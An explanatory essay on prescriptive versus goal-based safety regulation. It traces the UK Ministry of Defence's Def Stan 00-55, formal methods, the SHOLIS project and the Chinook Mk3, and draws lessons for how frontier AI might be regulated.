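# Why prescriptive software safety standards were withdrawn and what AI regulation should learn

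## What is the difference between prescribing a technique and requiring an outcome?

Safety regulations are binding rules that governments use to try to limit the harm done by industries and their products. Regulators must decide whether to tell a company how to build a product or what the product must achieve. The UK Ministry of Defence has taken both approaches in successive issues of Def Stan 00-55, its standard for safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure could injure or kill people. Legislators now face the same choice over artificial intelligence.

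Prescriptive regulation names the technique, design or process to use. Goal-based regulation states a safety goal and leaves the means to the regulated party, who must justify the claim that those means meet it. Penny, Eaton and colleagues, who worked for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority and the safety consultancy Adelard, illustrate the difference with a cliff in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (2001), which describes draft software rules for air traffic control. A prescriptive rule would be "You shall install a 1 meter high rail at the edge of the cliff", while a goal-based rule would require the owner to prevent people from falling off.

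An inspector can enforce the rail rule with a tape measure. An owner who has put up the rail has complied, even if small children can crawl under it. Under the goal, the owner may build a wall or move the footpath fifty metres inland, but must persuade the inspector that this is enough, and the inspector must be competent to judge. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a paper for the UK business department, makes the same contrast with driving. The regulator sets a 70 mph limit in advance, so a police officer with a radar gun can determine whether a driver broke it without judging whether 70 was safe in fog. If the law instead requires people to drive no faster than is prudent, each driver must judge what speed is prudent while driving, and the officer must decide whether the driver got it right.

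Both options are awkward for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give as examples the requirement that AI systems should be safe and secure, and the requirement that developers must fine-tune their models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. A regulator who writes the training method into law has to believe that it works and will keep working for models nobody has built yet. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and that many safety practices are still at an early stage.

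A regulator who requires a model to be "safe and secure" has a different problem, which is how to tell whether a model meets that requirement. Agreed measures of performance exist for some tasks, such as reading medical scans, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that most human activities have none. Developers and government institutes run evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, doubt that uniform tests can cover a general-purpose model. The standard brake test is enough for an AI-assisted braking system because the system has one job, but a language model's uses are open-ended.

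A regulator might also regulate how a company runs itself, rather than the techniques it uses or the results it achieves. Several AI developers already publish a safety framework, a statement of which risks the company tracks and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds, and a law could require one. It is not obvious where this kind of rule would fit in the cliff example.

### Four kinds of rule

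The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) gives a fuller classification. The US pipeline safety regulator had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" rules. The committee found that people used both labels inconsistently, so it sorted rules along two dimensions instead.

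The first dimension is whether a rule specifies means or ends. A means-based rule requires an action, such as fitting a particular type of valve or inspecting equipment at set intervals, while an ends-based rule requires a result, such as keeping sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit.

The second dimension is whether a rule addresses one contributor to a harm, which the committee calls "micro", or the harm as a whole, which it calls "macro". US car safety standards are mostly micro, with separate requirements for lighting, braking, stability and the protection of occupants. The US fuel economy rule is macro because carmakers must meet an average across their fleet, and they can do so with lighter cars, smaller engines or a different mix of models.

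Crossing the two dimensions gives four types:

- Prescriptive rules are narrow and aim at means. An example is an order to build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel.
- Performance-based rules are narrow and aim at ends. They set a measurable result and check whether the company achieves it, as when a building's owner must show that everyone inside can get out within a stated time.
- Management-based rules are broad and aim at means. They require an organisation to plan, document and follow its own procedures for managing risk.
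- General-duty and liability rules are broad and aim at ends. US employers, for instance, must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, and US law makes offshore oil operators pay for spills.

Some rules do not fit these categories neatly. The fuel economy rule, for example, is broad and aims at an end, but it sets a number the regulator can check, so in practice it is more like an emissions limit than a general duty.

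### One software requirement, written four ways

As a hypothetical example, air traffic control software must not show controllers old aircraft positions as though they were current.

A prescriptive version of this requirement would probably name two techniques, formal methods and static analysis. Formal methods specify software in mathematical notation and prove properties of the specification or the code. NASA's *Formal Methods Specification and Analysis Guidebook* covers their use on aerospace and avionics software. Static analysis examines code for faults without running it. IEEE's *Static Analysis* explains that it can reason about every possible run of a program, whereas a test observes only one. Standards that prescribe techniques often vary them by integrity level, a grade based on the harm the software's failure could do, which determines how rigorously the software must be developed.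 A display that controllers rely on to keep aircraft apart would get a high grade, and the canteen menu on the same network would get none.

| Type of rule | What the supplier must do | What the regulator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Specify the position-update function in a formal notation, prove that the code matches the specification, and run static analysis on every release | The proofs and the analysis records |
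| Performance-based | Redraw every position within two seconds in a standard test with 200 aircraft on screen | The test result |
| Management-based | Identify the ways in which the display could mislead a controller, write a plan for dealing with them, follow the plan and review it every year | The plan, and the records of how staff carried it out |
| General duty or liability | Supply a display that does not endanger aircraft, and pay if it does | Often nothing until something goes wrong |

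The same faulty display can pass under almost every version of the rule. Suppose it freezes for ten seconds on a night with 300 aircraft in view, and no accident follows. Under the performance-based rule, the supplier has complied because the test stopped at 200 aircraft. Under the prescriptive rule, it has complied if the specification left out heavy traffic and the proofs were otherwise sound. Under the management-based rule, it has complied if it followed its plan, though the next yearly review ought to reveal the freeze. Nobody can claim damages, because nobody was harmed, but a regulator with a general-duty clause might argue that the supplier should have recognised the hazard.

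The regulator would respond differently under each rule. If the rule prescribes a technique, the regulator could require the specification to cover heavy traffic. If it requires an outcome, the regulator could raise the test to 400 aircraft. Under the management-based rule, the regulator would ask why the supplier's own search for hazards missed this one. The best remedy depends on how well the regulator understands the fault and whether anyone can measure the result.

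### Where the safety case fits

No row in the table requires the supplier to argue, before anyone uses the display, that the display as a whole is safe. A safety case is meant to do this. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A good safety case gives its reader assurance, which in this field means justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety.

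For the air traffic display, the rule might require the supplier to show, by argument and evidence, that the risk of the display misleading a controller is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this British test, a company must reduce a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The test applies only to tolerable risks. The Ministry of Defence requires intolerable risks to be reduced whatever the cost.

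Writers on regulation disagree about which of the four categories this rule belongs in. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the chapter that sets out the committee's scheme, lists both "safety case regulation" and "goal-based regulation" as common names for management-based rules. Although a goal is an end, the rule also requires an action. A supplier that builds a perfectly safe display but writes no safety case has broken the rule, because, as Penny and colleagues state explicitly, the regulator needs convincing evidence as well as a safe system. The required action concerns the whole risk, which is how the committee defines the management-based type.

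Decker draws the line elsewhere. In Decker's account, a regulator enforcing a management-based rule checks whether the company has adequate plans and follows them, but does not assess the results. A goal-based rule requires the results themselves. On that view, the safety case belongs with goal-based rules, because a supplier with exemplary procedures but a weak argument about its product should fail. Penny and colleagues would agree, since they say goal-based rules require suppliers to move from documenting how hard people tried to providing evidence of how the system behaves.

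Both readings are defensible and compatible. A safety case rule sets a broad end, requires one means (the written justification) and leaves the other means open. In practice, such a rule differs from the four versions in the table because it treats the frozen screen as what the Ministry of Defence calls counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim. If the supplier has argued that the display never shows stale positions, ten seconds of stale positions undermine that argument, even if the supplier passed a test or followed a plan.

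A supplier working to a goal may still prove its code correct and run static analysis on it, then include the results in the safety case as evidence. Penny and colleagues also accept compliance with a prescriptive standard as useful support, but they expect the supplier to add evidence about the product itself, from testing, analysis or experience in service. Their draft air traffic rules kept a form of grading, a five-step scale that looks much like a set of integrity levels, but they warn readers not to confuse the two. Integrity levels help a supplier choose suitable practices, whereas the five steps set how rigorous an argument, and how much evidence, the regulator wants to see.

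The change of role matters most for off-the-shelf software, which a supplier buys already written, often without access to its source code or development records. The supplier may be unable to comply with a rule about how programmers must write the code, or even to find out whether the original programmers did, but if the rule instead requires evidence of safety, the supplier can at least try to gather it from other sources. The Ministry of Defence's 2023 standard applies in full to off-the-shelf products. A contractor may rely on a different standard that the product already meets, but must show that this standard yields equivalent evidence and make up any shortfall.

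### Between the two ends

"Prescriptive" and "goal-based" are the ends of a range, and most real rules lie somewhere between them. A regulator could require the cliff's owner to prevent falls, to prevent them with a barrier, to build a barrier that holds when an adult leans on it, or to put up a one-metre rail. Each successive wording moves another decision from the owner to the regulator. Schuett and colleagues describe a similar range for AI, from high-level principles such as "safe and secure" to specific rules. Besides the compulsory training method, their examples of specific rules include a requirement to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol, which prescribes the test but not how the model is trained. They add that the right degree of detail can vary between requirements and over time. Decker, who looked at regulators in several sectors, found that pure versions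 of either approach are rare and prefers to describe rules as more like one or the other.

A single rule can also combine the types. In an example from the National Academies, an employer must supply protective equipment (a means) that has passed tests for fire and impact resistance (ends). Coglianese and Crum want AI companies to design and run their own risk management systems, and think this is compatible with narrow prescriptive rules where the right response is clear, such as requiring a chatbot to direct a user who asks about self-harm to a crisis line. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a set of proposals for the UK, combines a precise measure with broad principles. The computing power used to train a model could determine how strict the requirements on it are, but companies would work out how to meet them.

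Because of this mixing, a rule's name is a poor guide to its content. The US pipeline regulator called its integrity management rules "performance-based", presumably because they gave operators some freedom, but the rules required a management programme and set no level of performance. Politicians who call for AI "guardrails" may mean a fixed design or a fixed test score, and Coglianese and Crum use the word for both. Penny and colleagues, writing in 2001 when Def Stan 00-55 was still in force, counted parts of it as goal-based, although its name has become shorthand for compulsory mathematics.

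## What did Def Stan 00-55 require, and could developers meet it?

The 1991 version of Def Stan 00-55 required suppliers of safety-critical software to specify it mathematically and to prove that the code met the specification. At least one supplier did almost all of this for a fairly small naval system, building the software in 1996 and 1997. The Ministry of Defence replaced the 1991 version in August 1997.

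### How the standard arose

Some of the techniques came from the ministry's own scientists at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defence laboratory at Malvern. They had developed secret methods for analysing programs, which the government declassified in the 1970s so that civilian safety projects could use them. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) traces two commercial products to this work: MALPAS, a static analysis tool, and SPADE, which grew into SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada with its own analysis and proof tools.

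Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, traces the standard to the early 1980s, inside the ministry. Geary (1991), in *Safety Management*, writing from the ministry's naval engineering side, starts with a 1986 report by ACARD, a council that advised the government on research, expressing public concern about software in safety-critical applications. Geary writes that engineers had learned from failures of mechanical equipment because designs stayed stable long enough for the lessons to apply. Software was changing too fast for that, so the ministry did not wait for accidents to show which rules it needed.

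Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament, records that in April 1989 an MP asked whether the new standard would make formal methods compulsory. The minister, Mr Sainsbury, replied that consultation would determine how far it would do so. Later that month another MP asked why the ministry was writing its own standard when an international one for civilian industry was being developed. Sainsbury answered that no adequate standard existed for safety-related software in defence equipment, and that work on the international one had begun later than the ministry's (Hansard, 1989).

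### The dispute over the 1989 draft

The draft came out later that year. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond et al., 2000) reports that the early drafts required a formal specification, a formal design, and formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. The drafts even required formal arguments to support an executable prototype. Some suppliers objected that this was unrealistic with the technology of the time.

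The other complaint was cost. Barroca and McDermid, in *Formal Methods* (1992), describe a debate in which each side exaggerated the other's position. Sceptics said advocates promised a complete solution to the problems of safety-critical software, and advocates said sceptics thought formal methods almost useless. The more moderate sceptics thought the expense severely limited their use. Nobody had much experience on which to base a price. Geary reports that contractors who assessed systems under the companion standard, Def Stan 00-56, struggled to quote a fixed price for the whole job.

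Advocates replied that finding faults early saves money. Geary, defending the companion standard, said that correcting a design flaw after production typically costs 100 times as much as correcting it during specification and design. Advocates could also point out that a proof, unlike a test, covers every input. Jones and Thomas (2022), in the published version of their history, call formal methods essential for high-quality software but not a panacea. They consider it a huge challenge to show that a specification, formal or not, meets its users' needs.

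Both camps included people from industry. Thomas had co-founded Praxis, a software company that specialised in formal methods and later bought the firm behind SPARK, so a compulsory standard would have brought Praxis business. Yet Praxis staff also thought that some of the standard's requirements went beyond what existing tools could do. Ould (1991), in *Testing*, compared the standard's testing requirements with what was then possible and set a challenge for method and tool developers.

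Some people resisted formal methods for reasons other than feasibility. Jones's notes from one industrial project record that a fairly senior manager, told that a specification was "just mathematical notation", replied "I hate mathematics". Thomas remembers a later meeting at the UK's air traffic control company where someone objected to giving the regulator formal proofs as safety evidence, for fear that it would always demand such strong evidence in future.

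### What changed in 1991

The ministry issued 00-55 as an interim standard on 5 April 1991, with formal methods still compulsory. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, noted that the mandate covered a large and influential part of UK industry. The standard applied only to the development of safety-critical software, not to the safety of the whole system, according to the summary in GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards. It could also cover developers' tools, such as compilers, if a hazard analysis showed that they were safety-critical.

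The hazard analysis therefore determined who had to do the mathematics. The companion standard, 00-56, set out how to do the analysis, and Geary lists what the ministry changed in that standard after trying the 1989 draft on live projects. The 1991 version refined the grading of software, which the draft had made too simple. It let industries with mature safety practices apply their established design rules in place of deep analysis. It also took account of the human operator, and of the possibility that a defensive weapon that fails to fire endangers more people than one that malfunctions.

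A project could also try to stay outside the standards' scope. *Safety Aspects of Hebrides Artillery Range Computer & Communications System Update*, by Abate, Wilkinson and Richardson, describes a new computer system for a missile range. The project was one of the first to work to drafts of the two standards. The paper names the consultancy Adelard, which later helped to explain goal-based rules for air traffic control, as the author of both. The range's policy statement overrode the drafts wherever they conflicted. Contractors only had to follow the "spirit" of the drafts for safety-critical processes, and the meaning of that phrase later caused "some heartache".

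The ministry hoped that the range computer would not be safety-critical. A human safety officer would make every decision to stop a launch or destroy a missile in flight, and the computer would only supply information. But Abate and colleagues recognised that the most dangerous failure was a display that misled this officer. Keeping a person in charge could change the software's classification without removing that danger.

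### The demands, with a small example

Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* (2000) lists the technical demands of the 1991 version: a formal specification, proof of both the specification and the code, static analysis of information flow, timing and memory use, and fully independent verification. The example below shows what each involves for a hypothetical alarm that warns a ship's crew when the wind is too strong for a helicopter to land.

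A formal specification states what the software must do in notation with only one meaning.

```
wind, limit    : whole numbers from 0 to 100 (knots)
sensor_failed  : true or false
alarm          : on or off

Rule 1:  if wind > limit,   then alarm = on
Rule 2:  if wind <= limit,  then alarm = off
Rule 3:  if sensor_failed,  then alarm = on
```

Proof of the specification checks that the rules are consistent. One property to prove is that, for every combination of inputs, some setting of the alarm satisfies all three rules. The proof fails here because Rules 2 and 3 can conflict. If the sensor has failed while showing a wind of 10 knots, and the limit is 30, Rule 2 requires the alarm to be off and Rule 3 requires it to be on. An engineer who attempts the proof finds the contradiction before anyone has written code, and can repair it by applying Rule 2 only when the sensor works. The alarm should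 then be on exactly when the sensor has failed or the wind exceeds the limit.

Proof of the code shows that the program does what the repaired specification requires.

```
if sensor_failed or wind > limit then
    alarm := on
else
    alarm := off
end if

To prove:  alarm = on exactly when
           (sensor_failed or wind > limit)
```

The program can take two paths. On the first, the condition is true and the alarm is on, and on the second, the condition is false and the alarm is off. For each path, a tool generates a statement to prove, called a verification condition. Both paths agree with the specification, so the proof is complete. If the programmer had typed `>=` instead of `>`, the verification condition for the first path would be false, because a wind of exactly 30 knots would set off the alarm when the specification requires it to be off. A tester would catch this only by trying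 a wind equal to the limit.

Developers can use the same method to show that a program will not crash. Suppose the computer can store numbers up to 127 and must average two wind readings.

```
average := (wind_1 + wind_2) / 2

To prove:  wind_1 + wind_2 <= 127
```

With readings of up to 100 knots, the sum could reach 200, so the proof fails and the programmer must store the sum in a larger space.

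Information flow analysis checks which data can influence which results. The programmer declares the permitted influences, and a tool compares them with the code.

```
Declared:  alarm depends on wind, limit, sensor_failed

if page_on_screen = help then
    alarm := off
end if

To prove:  nothing else can affect alarm
```

The tool would report that `page_on_screen` also affects the alarm. When critical and non-critical functions share a computer, developers can use this check to show that a fault in the help pages will not corrupt the alarm's data.

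Timing analysis finds the longest that a piece of code can take.

```
for each of 20 sensors loop
    check the reading      (at most 50 statements)
end loop

To prove:  the loop ends within 20 milliseconds
```

The loop executes at most 1,000 statements. If the computer executes at least 100,000 a second, the loop takes no more than 10 milliseconds.

Memory analysis adds up the space that procedures need while they wait for one another to finish.

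```
Main   (200 bytes) calls Update  (300 bytes)
Main               calls Display (250 bytes)
Update             calls Check   (100 bytes)

To prove:  the program needs at most 1,000 bytes
```

The chain that needs the most memory is Main, Update and Check, at 600 bytes. The sum is this easy only if no procedure calls itself and the program never claims extra memory as it runs. SPARK forbids procedures from calling themselves and almost entirely prevents programs from claiming more memory. It leaves out many other features of Ada for similar reasons.

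Independent verification means that people outside the development team check the work. They might write tests from the specification without looking at the code.

```
limit := 30
wind = 30, sensor working  ->  expect alarm = off
wind = 31, sensor working  ->  expect alarm = on
wind = 10, sensor failed   ->  expect alarm = on
```

The developers have already proved this property, but a proof can rest on a mistaken assumption, and it covers the source code rather than the compiled program running on a real machine. The contents list in SAI Global's *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT2)/1(1991)* (1991) includes separate guidance on the design team, the verification and validation team, and an independent safety auditor. In practice, independence could be modest. On the Hebrides project, the auditor could work for a subcontractor in the consortium being audited, as long as the auditor reported to different managers.

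### SHOLIS

The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) compares sensor readings with the limits for a given helicopter and manoeuvre, and sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. Praxis wrote the software as a subcontractor. Chapman describes SHOLIS as the first system that attempted to meet all the requirements of the 1991 standard.

Its requirements documents contained more than 4,000 statements. The formal specification, written in English and the mathematical notation Z, was about 300 pages long. The program had about 14,000 executable statements, and the engineers wrote 74,000 lines of annotations so that the SPARK tools could analyse and prove it. About eight engineers, four of them working on proofs, spent a total of 19 person-years on the project.

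The specification and design needed about 150 proofs, which filled 500 pages. The code produced about 9,000 verification conditions, of which 5,900 concerned crashes such as overflow and division by zero, and 3,100 concerned function and safety. A tool proved 6,800 automatically, and the engineers proved almost all the rest with an interactive proof program. The exceptions were a few conditions that depended on missing descriptions of hardware and a few that closely repeated earlier proofs. The engineers proved full agreement with the specification only for code at the highest of four integrity levels, but they checked all the code for crashes, because a crash anywhere could stop the critical parts from running.

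The team also recorded where it found faults and how much effort each activity took. *Fault Breakdown*, a university teaching slide, presents the figures as shown below. For activities meant mainly to find faults, the last column divides the share of faults by the share of effort.

| Activity | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Faults relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.25 | 5 | – |
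| Proof of specification and design | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| High-level design | 1.5 | 2 | – |
| Detailed design, coding and informal tests | 26.25 | 17 | – |
| Unit testing (of separate parts) | 15.75 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Integration testing | 1.25 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Proof of code | 5.25 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| System validation testing | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Acceptance testing | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Other, including management and training | 8 | 32 | – |

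Proof of the specification and unit testing each found about 50 of the project's 330 faults. The specification proofs took roughly half a person-year, and the unit tests took nearly five. Both kinds of proof together took only 7% of the effort, which is hard to reconcile with the suppliers' fear of ruinous cost. That figure excludes writing the formal specification, which Praxis would have done anyway, but a supplier new to Z would have had to learn it first.

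The early proofs look more effective in the table partly because they were done when more faults remained to be found, although two teams had already reviewed the specification by then. A comparison between two groups working on the specification at the same time is better evidence for proof. The proof engineers found 50 faults in it, while independent verifiers, who spent similar effort writing system tests from it, found four. King and colleagues attribute the difference to the deeper understanding of a specification that engineers need to prove things about it.

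The code proofs are harder to judge because much of the unit testing came before them. When the team re-examined a few of the faults those tests had found, it concluded that proof would have caught them too. The code proofs also revealed a serious fault that the tests had missed, which a developer could then reproduce by pressing a few buttons. But testing exposed errors in two critical calculations that the proof tools could not check, because the tools could not handle rounding precisely.

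Three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which built SHOLIS and sold the SPARK tools, and the fourth was an academic who specialised in formal methods. They acknowledge that the project was a commercial development rather than an experiment, that 330 faults are too few to be conclusive, and that the team had not analysed how serious the faults were. It is also unclear what counted as a fault. *The Value of Verification*, a 1999 conference paper on the same project by King, Hammond and colleagues, defined a fault as any error that required a change, including clerical slips. The 2000 article counts only errors that could have led to a fault in the delivered system, yet its percentages are almost the same.

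Counting faults also gives a fault that would appear every day the same weight as one that would appear once in a century. This may matter for SHOLIS, because most of the faults found by the code proofs would have caused trouble only in very unlikely circumstances, while some found by unit and integration testing could have appeared in realistic use.

King and colleagues also doubt that they could have achieved as much on a more complicated system. SHOLIS ran as a single process on a single processor, with a duplicate for backup, but the formal description of what one procedure had to achieve was still 315 lines long. A description for the scheduler, which combined all the functions, would have been at least ten times as long, so the team proved only selected safety properties at that level. The device drivers had no formal specification, and the compiler had a bug, which the team avoided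 by switching off the faulty feature.

The ministry's standard required the proofs, but nobody on the customer's side inspected them. Praxis's own verification team, which was separate from the developers, reviewed a sample of the specification proofs and found only typographical errors.

The objection about technology has weakened with time. Chapman (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, recalls waiting overnight or for whole weekends in 1996 while the proof tool ran on the larger parts of SHOLIS. Twenty years later, the tools could re-prove the whole program in a few minutes.

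### A project that left the rules until last

Chapman's 2000 paper reports successes with SPARK on a smart-card system and on the C-130J transport aircraft, but it also describes an unnamed project that went badly. The project was a real-time control system at the highest integrity level. The developers chose SPARK to satisfy the regulatory requirements, but they drew the design in a software tool that generated ordinary Ada and planned to convert the result to SPARK after testing.

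Design and coding went quickly at first, but the tool had put all the program's data in one shared space. Good practice in SPARK is to divide data among separate parts of the program and hide the details. Some of the generated code also broke SPARK's rules. The developers had to change code late in the project, and they felt the changes distorted their design. Progress slowed, the assembled system did not meet its requirements, and at the time of writing the project was reconsidering what the system should do.

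Chapman blames the late conversion. As a SPARK specialist at Praxis, Chapman had a reason to fault the developers' use of the language rather than the language itself, and the account does not establish that the system would have worked without the conversion. But a nuclear project had a similar expense. According to Jones and Thomas, the UK's nuclear inspectorate required formal verification of a protection system whose specifications were not in a formal notation. Engineers had to translate the specifications into mathematics by hand before they could use MALPAS to compare the code with them. The work lasted from 1989 to 1993, occupied more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million. A review by the operator, Nuclear Electric, attributed the high cost largely to the translation.

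A requirement to use a particular language or notation is therefore much easier to meet at the start of a project than at the end. Even the SHOLIS team, which planned for proof from the beginning, added many of the proof annotations later than intended because of time pressure.

### Issue 2

The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), known as Issue 2, replaced the interim standard on 1 August 1997. The ministry widened the scope from safety-critical software to all safety-related software, including software whose failure would do less harm.

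Issue 2 also required a software safety case, which is much of what a goal-based standard requires. Unlike a goal-based standard, it also prescribed the techniques for producing much of the evidence. So when the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete in April 2005 (Jolliffe, 2014, *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*), its suppliers had already been writing software safety cases for several years.

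## Why did the Ministry of Defence withdraw the standard in 2005?

According to the record, the ministry withdrew the standard because it no longer wanted to tell suppliers which techniques to use and wanted more freedom to buy existing software. There is only circumstantial evidence that the cost of formal methods or the trouble over eight Chinook helicopters influenced the decision.

The Ministry of Defence issued the replacement for Def Stan 00-55 before withdrawing it. The replacement was Issue 3 of Def Stan 00-56, the companion standard on safety management, which is dated 17 December 2004. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, gives January 2005 as the month of release. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005. Jolliffe recalls an expectation that 00-56 would then provide the guidance on developing and buying safety-related software.

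The ministry withdrew the 1997 issue of the standard, not the 1991 version that had started the argument over compulsory mathematics. Its replacement, the new 00-56, was still provisional and carried an "interim" label until June 2007.

### The reasons on record

Hamilton told an Australian workshop that the new 00-56 moved away from mandating specific processes and relied on safety cases instead. Hamilton highlighted its flexibility, especially for systems with commercial off-the-shelf components. The ministry had consulted industry. Hamilton expected both suppliers and buyers to find the change difficult because they would need new skills.

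This is mainly an argument for the new standard. In the paper's abstract, Hamilton does not say that formal methods had failed or cost too much, or that 00-55 had let a dangerous system into service. Jolliffe's recollection suggests another reason: if 00-56 was going to cover software, the ministry would have had little use for a second standard on the same subject.

### Robens, Piper Alpha and the case against prescription

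By this time much of British safety regulation had also moved towards requiring explicit safety cases. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) lists military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear power as fields that already required them.

Penny and colleagues, who were drafting goal-based rules themselves, name two reports as major influences on British regulators. The first, published in 1972, came from Lord Robens's committee on safety and health at work. The second, published in 1990, came from Lord Cullen's public inquiry into Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where explosions and fire killed 167 people in 1988. Neither report was about software, but Penny and colleagues take three arguments from them.

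One problem with prescriptive rules is that they obscure who is responsible for safety. If the law lists the actions a company must take, the company has done its duty once it has taken them. If an accident still happens, people blame the rules and whoever wrote them, even though the company was legally responsible for safety all along.

This applies well to software. Suppose a supplier uses the prescribed technique to prove that a ship's wind alarm sounds whenever the average wind exceeds the limit. The proof is sound, but gusts are what endanger the helicopter, and the alarm stays silent in a squall. In *Issues in the Application of Software Safety Standards*, Squair (2005) makes the related argument that wrong requirements are a major cause of software accidents and that a group of standards including 00-55 gives them too little weight.

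This argument applies less to the 1997 issue of 00-55 than to the 1991 version, because the 1997 issue also required a software safety case, so a supplier could not meet its obligations with proofs alone. Proving a specification also catches some wrong requirements, as the SHOLIS engineers found, though it would not have caught the gust. Defence also differs from the industries that Robens and Cullen examined, because the ministry writes the standard, signs the contract and then owns the equipment, so if its rules are inadequate, it takes the blame and is left with the faulty equipment.

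Penny and colleagues also object that prescriptive rules are based on past experience, which in an innovative industry may be irrelevant to a new design or even make it more dangerous. They argue that the innovator is better placed than the regulator to make the design safe.

This objection fits Def Stan 00-55 poorly, since Geary had explained in 1991 that software was changing too fast for engineers to accumulate much experience. Squair makes almost the opposite criticism, that most software safety standards are a poor record of the state of the art because they define a process when they could have documented lessons learned. A rule about the thickness of a boiler wall is based on experience of many burst boilers, whereas in 1991 the rule that suppliers must specify software mathematically rested mostly on the expectation that it would help.

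In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby argues that prescribed methods work well in stable or slow-changing fields, because each edition of a standard can include what engineers learned from the last. His example is DO-178, the civil standard for airborne software. Prescribed methods are less suited to new problems and techniques. Rushby adds that standards of this kind assume the prescribed processes will achieve the safety goal, with no causal or evidential link between the two.

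That objection is fair for rules about staff training or document reviews, but it applies less to mathematical proof. Bishop and Bloomfield class a proof that code meets its specification as a deterministic argument, which shows that a claim about the system is true or false given some assumptions. They class compliance with quality management standards separately because it is only indirectly linked to the desired property. The proofs and static analysis in 00-55 produced evidence about the code itself, which is also what a goal-based regulator wants.

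The last argument from the two reports is that rules require whatever was best practice when they were written. Practice then improves, and eventually a company has to break the rule to use a better method.

It is hard to name a better technique that 00-55 excluded, even though a software standard ought to age faster than most. The techniques it required became more practical with time, as Chapman found when newer tools re-proved SHOLIS in minutes. But the standard did make it difficult to buy finished products whose makers had used other methods.

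Penny and colleagues add two commercial arguments. Restrictive rules can act as a barrier to trade, contrary to the aim of international agreements and European directives that promote open markets. They can also affect the cost and technical quality of what suppliers offer. Both arguments probably mattered to the ministry, which bought its helicopters from Boeing.

Leaving the means open also has drawbacks. *Objective vs Prescriptive Standards for Certification of Software Intensive Systems* (2011), a set of slides for a certification meeting, lists several. Because the goal-based approach is open-ended, it is vulnerable to ignorance or abuse. It is also more prone to confirmation bias, presumably because a supplier who has to argue that a product is safe will look for evidence that it is. Projects become harder to plan if engineers can change their priorities as they learn where the risks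 lie. The approach may also fit badly with product liability law in countries that rely more on written codes than on past cases. Prescription, by contrast, resembles the way engineers have traditionally certified things.

### Software that came without its records

Hamilton names only one practical problem, off-the-shelf software, and 00-55 made it worse. If a maker sells a finished program without its source code, engineers have nothing to analyse or prove, and it is too late to arrange independent checks during development. The ministry could pay someone to reconstruct the missing material, but the nuclear industry had already found out how expensive that could be.

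The ministry already knew about the problem in 1991, when its guidance included a chapter called "Use of Existing Software", according to the contents list from SAI Global. In November 1999 its procurement agency issued a policy on safety assurance for "non-developmental" software, meaning software not written specially for the project. Penny and colleagues describe this policy as similar to their own goal-based scheme. So about five years before it issued the new 00-56, the ministry had accepted in principle that a supplier could justify an alternative by argument. But the policy still lacked detailed guidance in 2001, so a supplier relying on it would have had to guess how much evidence was enough.

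Contractors who were free to make their own safety arguments did not always have the evidence to support them. Penny and colleagues report that some struggled with the parts of 00-55 and 00-56 that were already goal-based. Some had chosen off-the-shelf components with little evidence of integrity. Others had recorded faults but not how long the equipment had been running, so nobody could work out a failure rate. Safety specialists were scarce, and contractors often expected them to justify a system after others had designed it.

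The conference paper *Software Safety Arguments* proposes one way round the missing records, which is to sort evidence about software into categories that are largely independent of the development process. This does not rule out using existing standards. The paper calls these views "rather unconventional" and invites criticism, so the approach was hardly settled practice at the time.

### The Chinook Mk3

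In 1995 the ministry ordered 14 Chinook helicopters and decided that eight of them, the Mk3s, should have longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation for use by special forces. The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) explains how the cockpit went wrong. Some of the new displays would not fit into the existing cockpit, and the ministry's budget could not cover a fully digital one like that in the Dutch air force's Chinooks, so it chose a hybrid of the old analogue instruments and new digital systems.

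The hybrid cockpit depended on software. The contract did not require anyone to analyse the code and its documentation against UK defence standards, because the ministry thought it could base a safety case on the cockpit's similarity to the Dutch one. But no other Chinook had this combination of instruments, and the argument failed. By December 2001 the ministry had accepted all eight helicopters, which met or exceeded the contract's requirements. But the ministry could not show that the flight instruments met its own standards, so it allowed only limited trial flights, above 500 feet and clear of cloud, with the pilot navigating by what was visible outside.

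The National Audit Office's 2008 follow-up report, *Ministry of Defence*, put the total cost of the eight helicopters at £422 million, up from an original estimate of £259 million. The ministry had tried to make the special forces version airworthy, but progress was slow. In March 2007 it decided to convert the helicopters to something close to the ordinary model because it needed them in Afghanistan.

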